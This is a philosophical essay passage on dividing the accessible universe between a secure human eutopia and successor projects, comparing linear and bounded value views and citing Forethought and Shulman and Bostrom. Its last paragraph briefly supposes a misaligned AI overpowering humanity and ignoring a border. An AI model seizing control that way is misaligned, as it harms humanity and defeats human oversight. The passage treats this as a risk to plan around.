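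Forethought tentatively concludes that the linear view should have more influence than bounded views over choices between outcomes better than extinction. It mentions the reply that a supporter of an unbounded view who did not know what the world was like would want most of their influence in possible worlds where much more value is achievable than in ours. They might therefore accept very little influence here. This reply treats moral theories as if they could bargain, and bargaining is a better solution when the stars can be divided among the theories.

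### Dividing the universe instead of gambling

We don't need to put different theories' values on a common scale if one option is best on every theory. Suppose humans keep the solar system as a secure eutopia and leave the other stars to a successor project with a 10% chance of success. If the project fails, those stars stay empty but the humans survive.

| Plan | Linear view | Bounded view, n/(n + 1) |
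|---|---|---|
| Secure eutopia alone | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gamble everything | 10^21 | 0.1 |
| Keep one star and leave the rest to successors | 10^21 + 0.9 | 0.55 |

The divided plan is better than either alternative on both views. On the linear view, humans take only one star from the successors, and the eutopia exists whether or not the project succeeds. On the bounded view, the eutopia provides half the possible value for certain, and a successful project would add nearly all the rest. By the principle Beckstead and Thomas use, someone unsure which view is right should prefer this plan whatever their credence in each.

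Two groups with different values could make the same arrangement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case in which most people hold common-sense values and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia while the minority used all other accessible galaxies. Each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A bargain is also easier because some people value the solar system more than distant galaxies, while others do not mind where their resources are.

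*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses digital minds that might have much stronger claims to resources than humans. It compares giving everything to humans, giving everything to these minds, and giving the minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On a total utilitarian view, the last policy is about 99.99% as good as the best one. From an ordinary human perspective, it might also be over 90% as good as the best, because digital minds could make the world so rich that 0.01% of its resources would be a vast amount. The *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* adds that moral uncertainty gives some reason to create these minds, since some reasonable views consider their existence good and others neutral.

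A small share of the resources satisfies the bounded view, but the linear view is satisfied only if the successors use their stars well. They might hold a different linear view and fill the galaxies with something of little value. Forethought expects few gains from trade between linear views, because each favours using as many resources as possible for its own very specific purpose. Still, if only 1% of the successors' resources went to lives as good as those in the eutopia, this would amount to 10^20 eutopias.

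The division must also last, and a human region that depends on the goodwill of a far more powerful neighbour for five billion years is hardly secure. Forethought suggests that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would remove the need for trust. But the parties would have to agree to the contract first, and a small group that already controlled everything might have no reason to. A majority could also ban some uses of distant stars even if those uses mattered greatly to a minority.

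An early agreement could also leave more for others than a late one if people's desire for additional resources falls quickly at first and then stays constant. Such people are easy to satisfy while they are poor. Once they are rich, they value each further galaxy as much as the last, so they have less reason to give any up.

Threats could ruin the arrangement even if the contracts hold. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her resources. If Bob refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the world becomes worse by Bob's standards than if she had never existed. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. If bad things weigh heavily against good things, threats that are carried out could destroy most of the future's value even if they used only a small fraction of its resources. Forethought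 doubts that all groups would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable.

On some theories, what happens beyond the border also matters. Successors who never came near the solar system could still ruin the future as a whole if the badness among them were unlimited or, on variable value views, if there were merely a vast number of mediocre lives among them.

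The all-or-nothing choice returns if a failed project is likely to destroy the human region too. Let s be the probability that it does. On the bounded view, the divided plan is then worth

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (1 − s) × 0.5 = 0.55 − 0.45s.

This is better than the secure eutopia alone only if s is below about 11%. Above that figure, the project is worse on the bounded view but still better on the linear view, so the person again has to decide how to weigh the two views. A misaligned AI that could overpower humanity would probably not stop at the edge of the solar system. Dividing the universe is therefore most useful after people have learned to build successors that will respect a border, and much of the risk in the original gamble comes before then.
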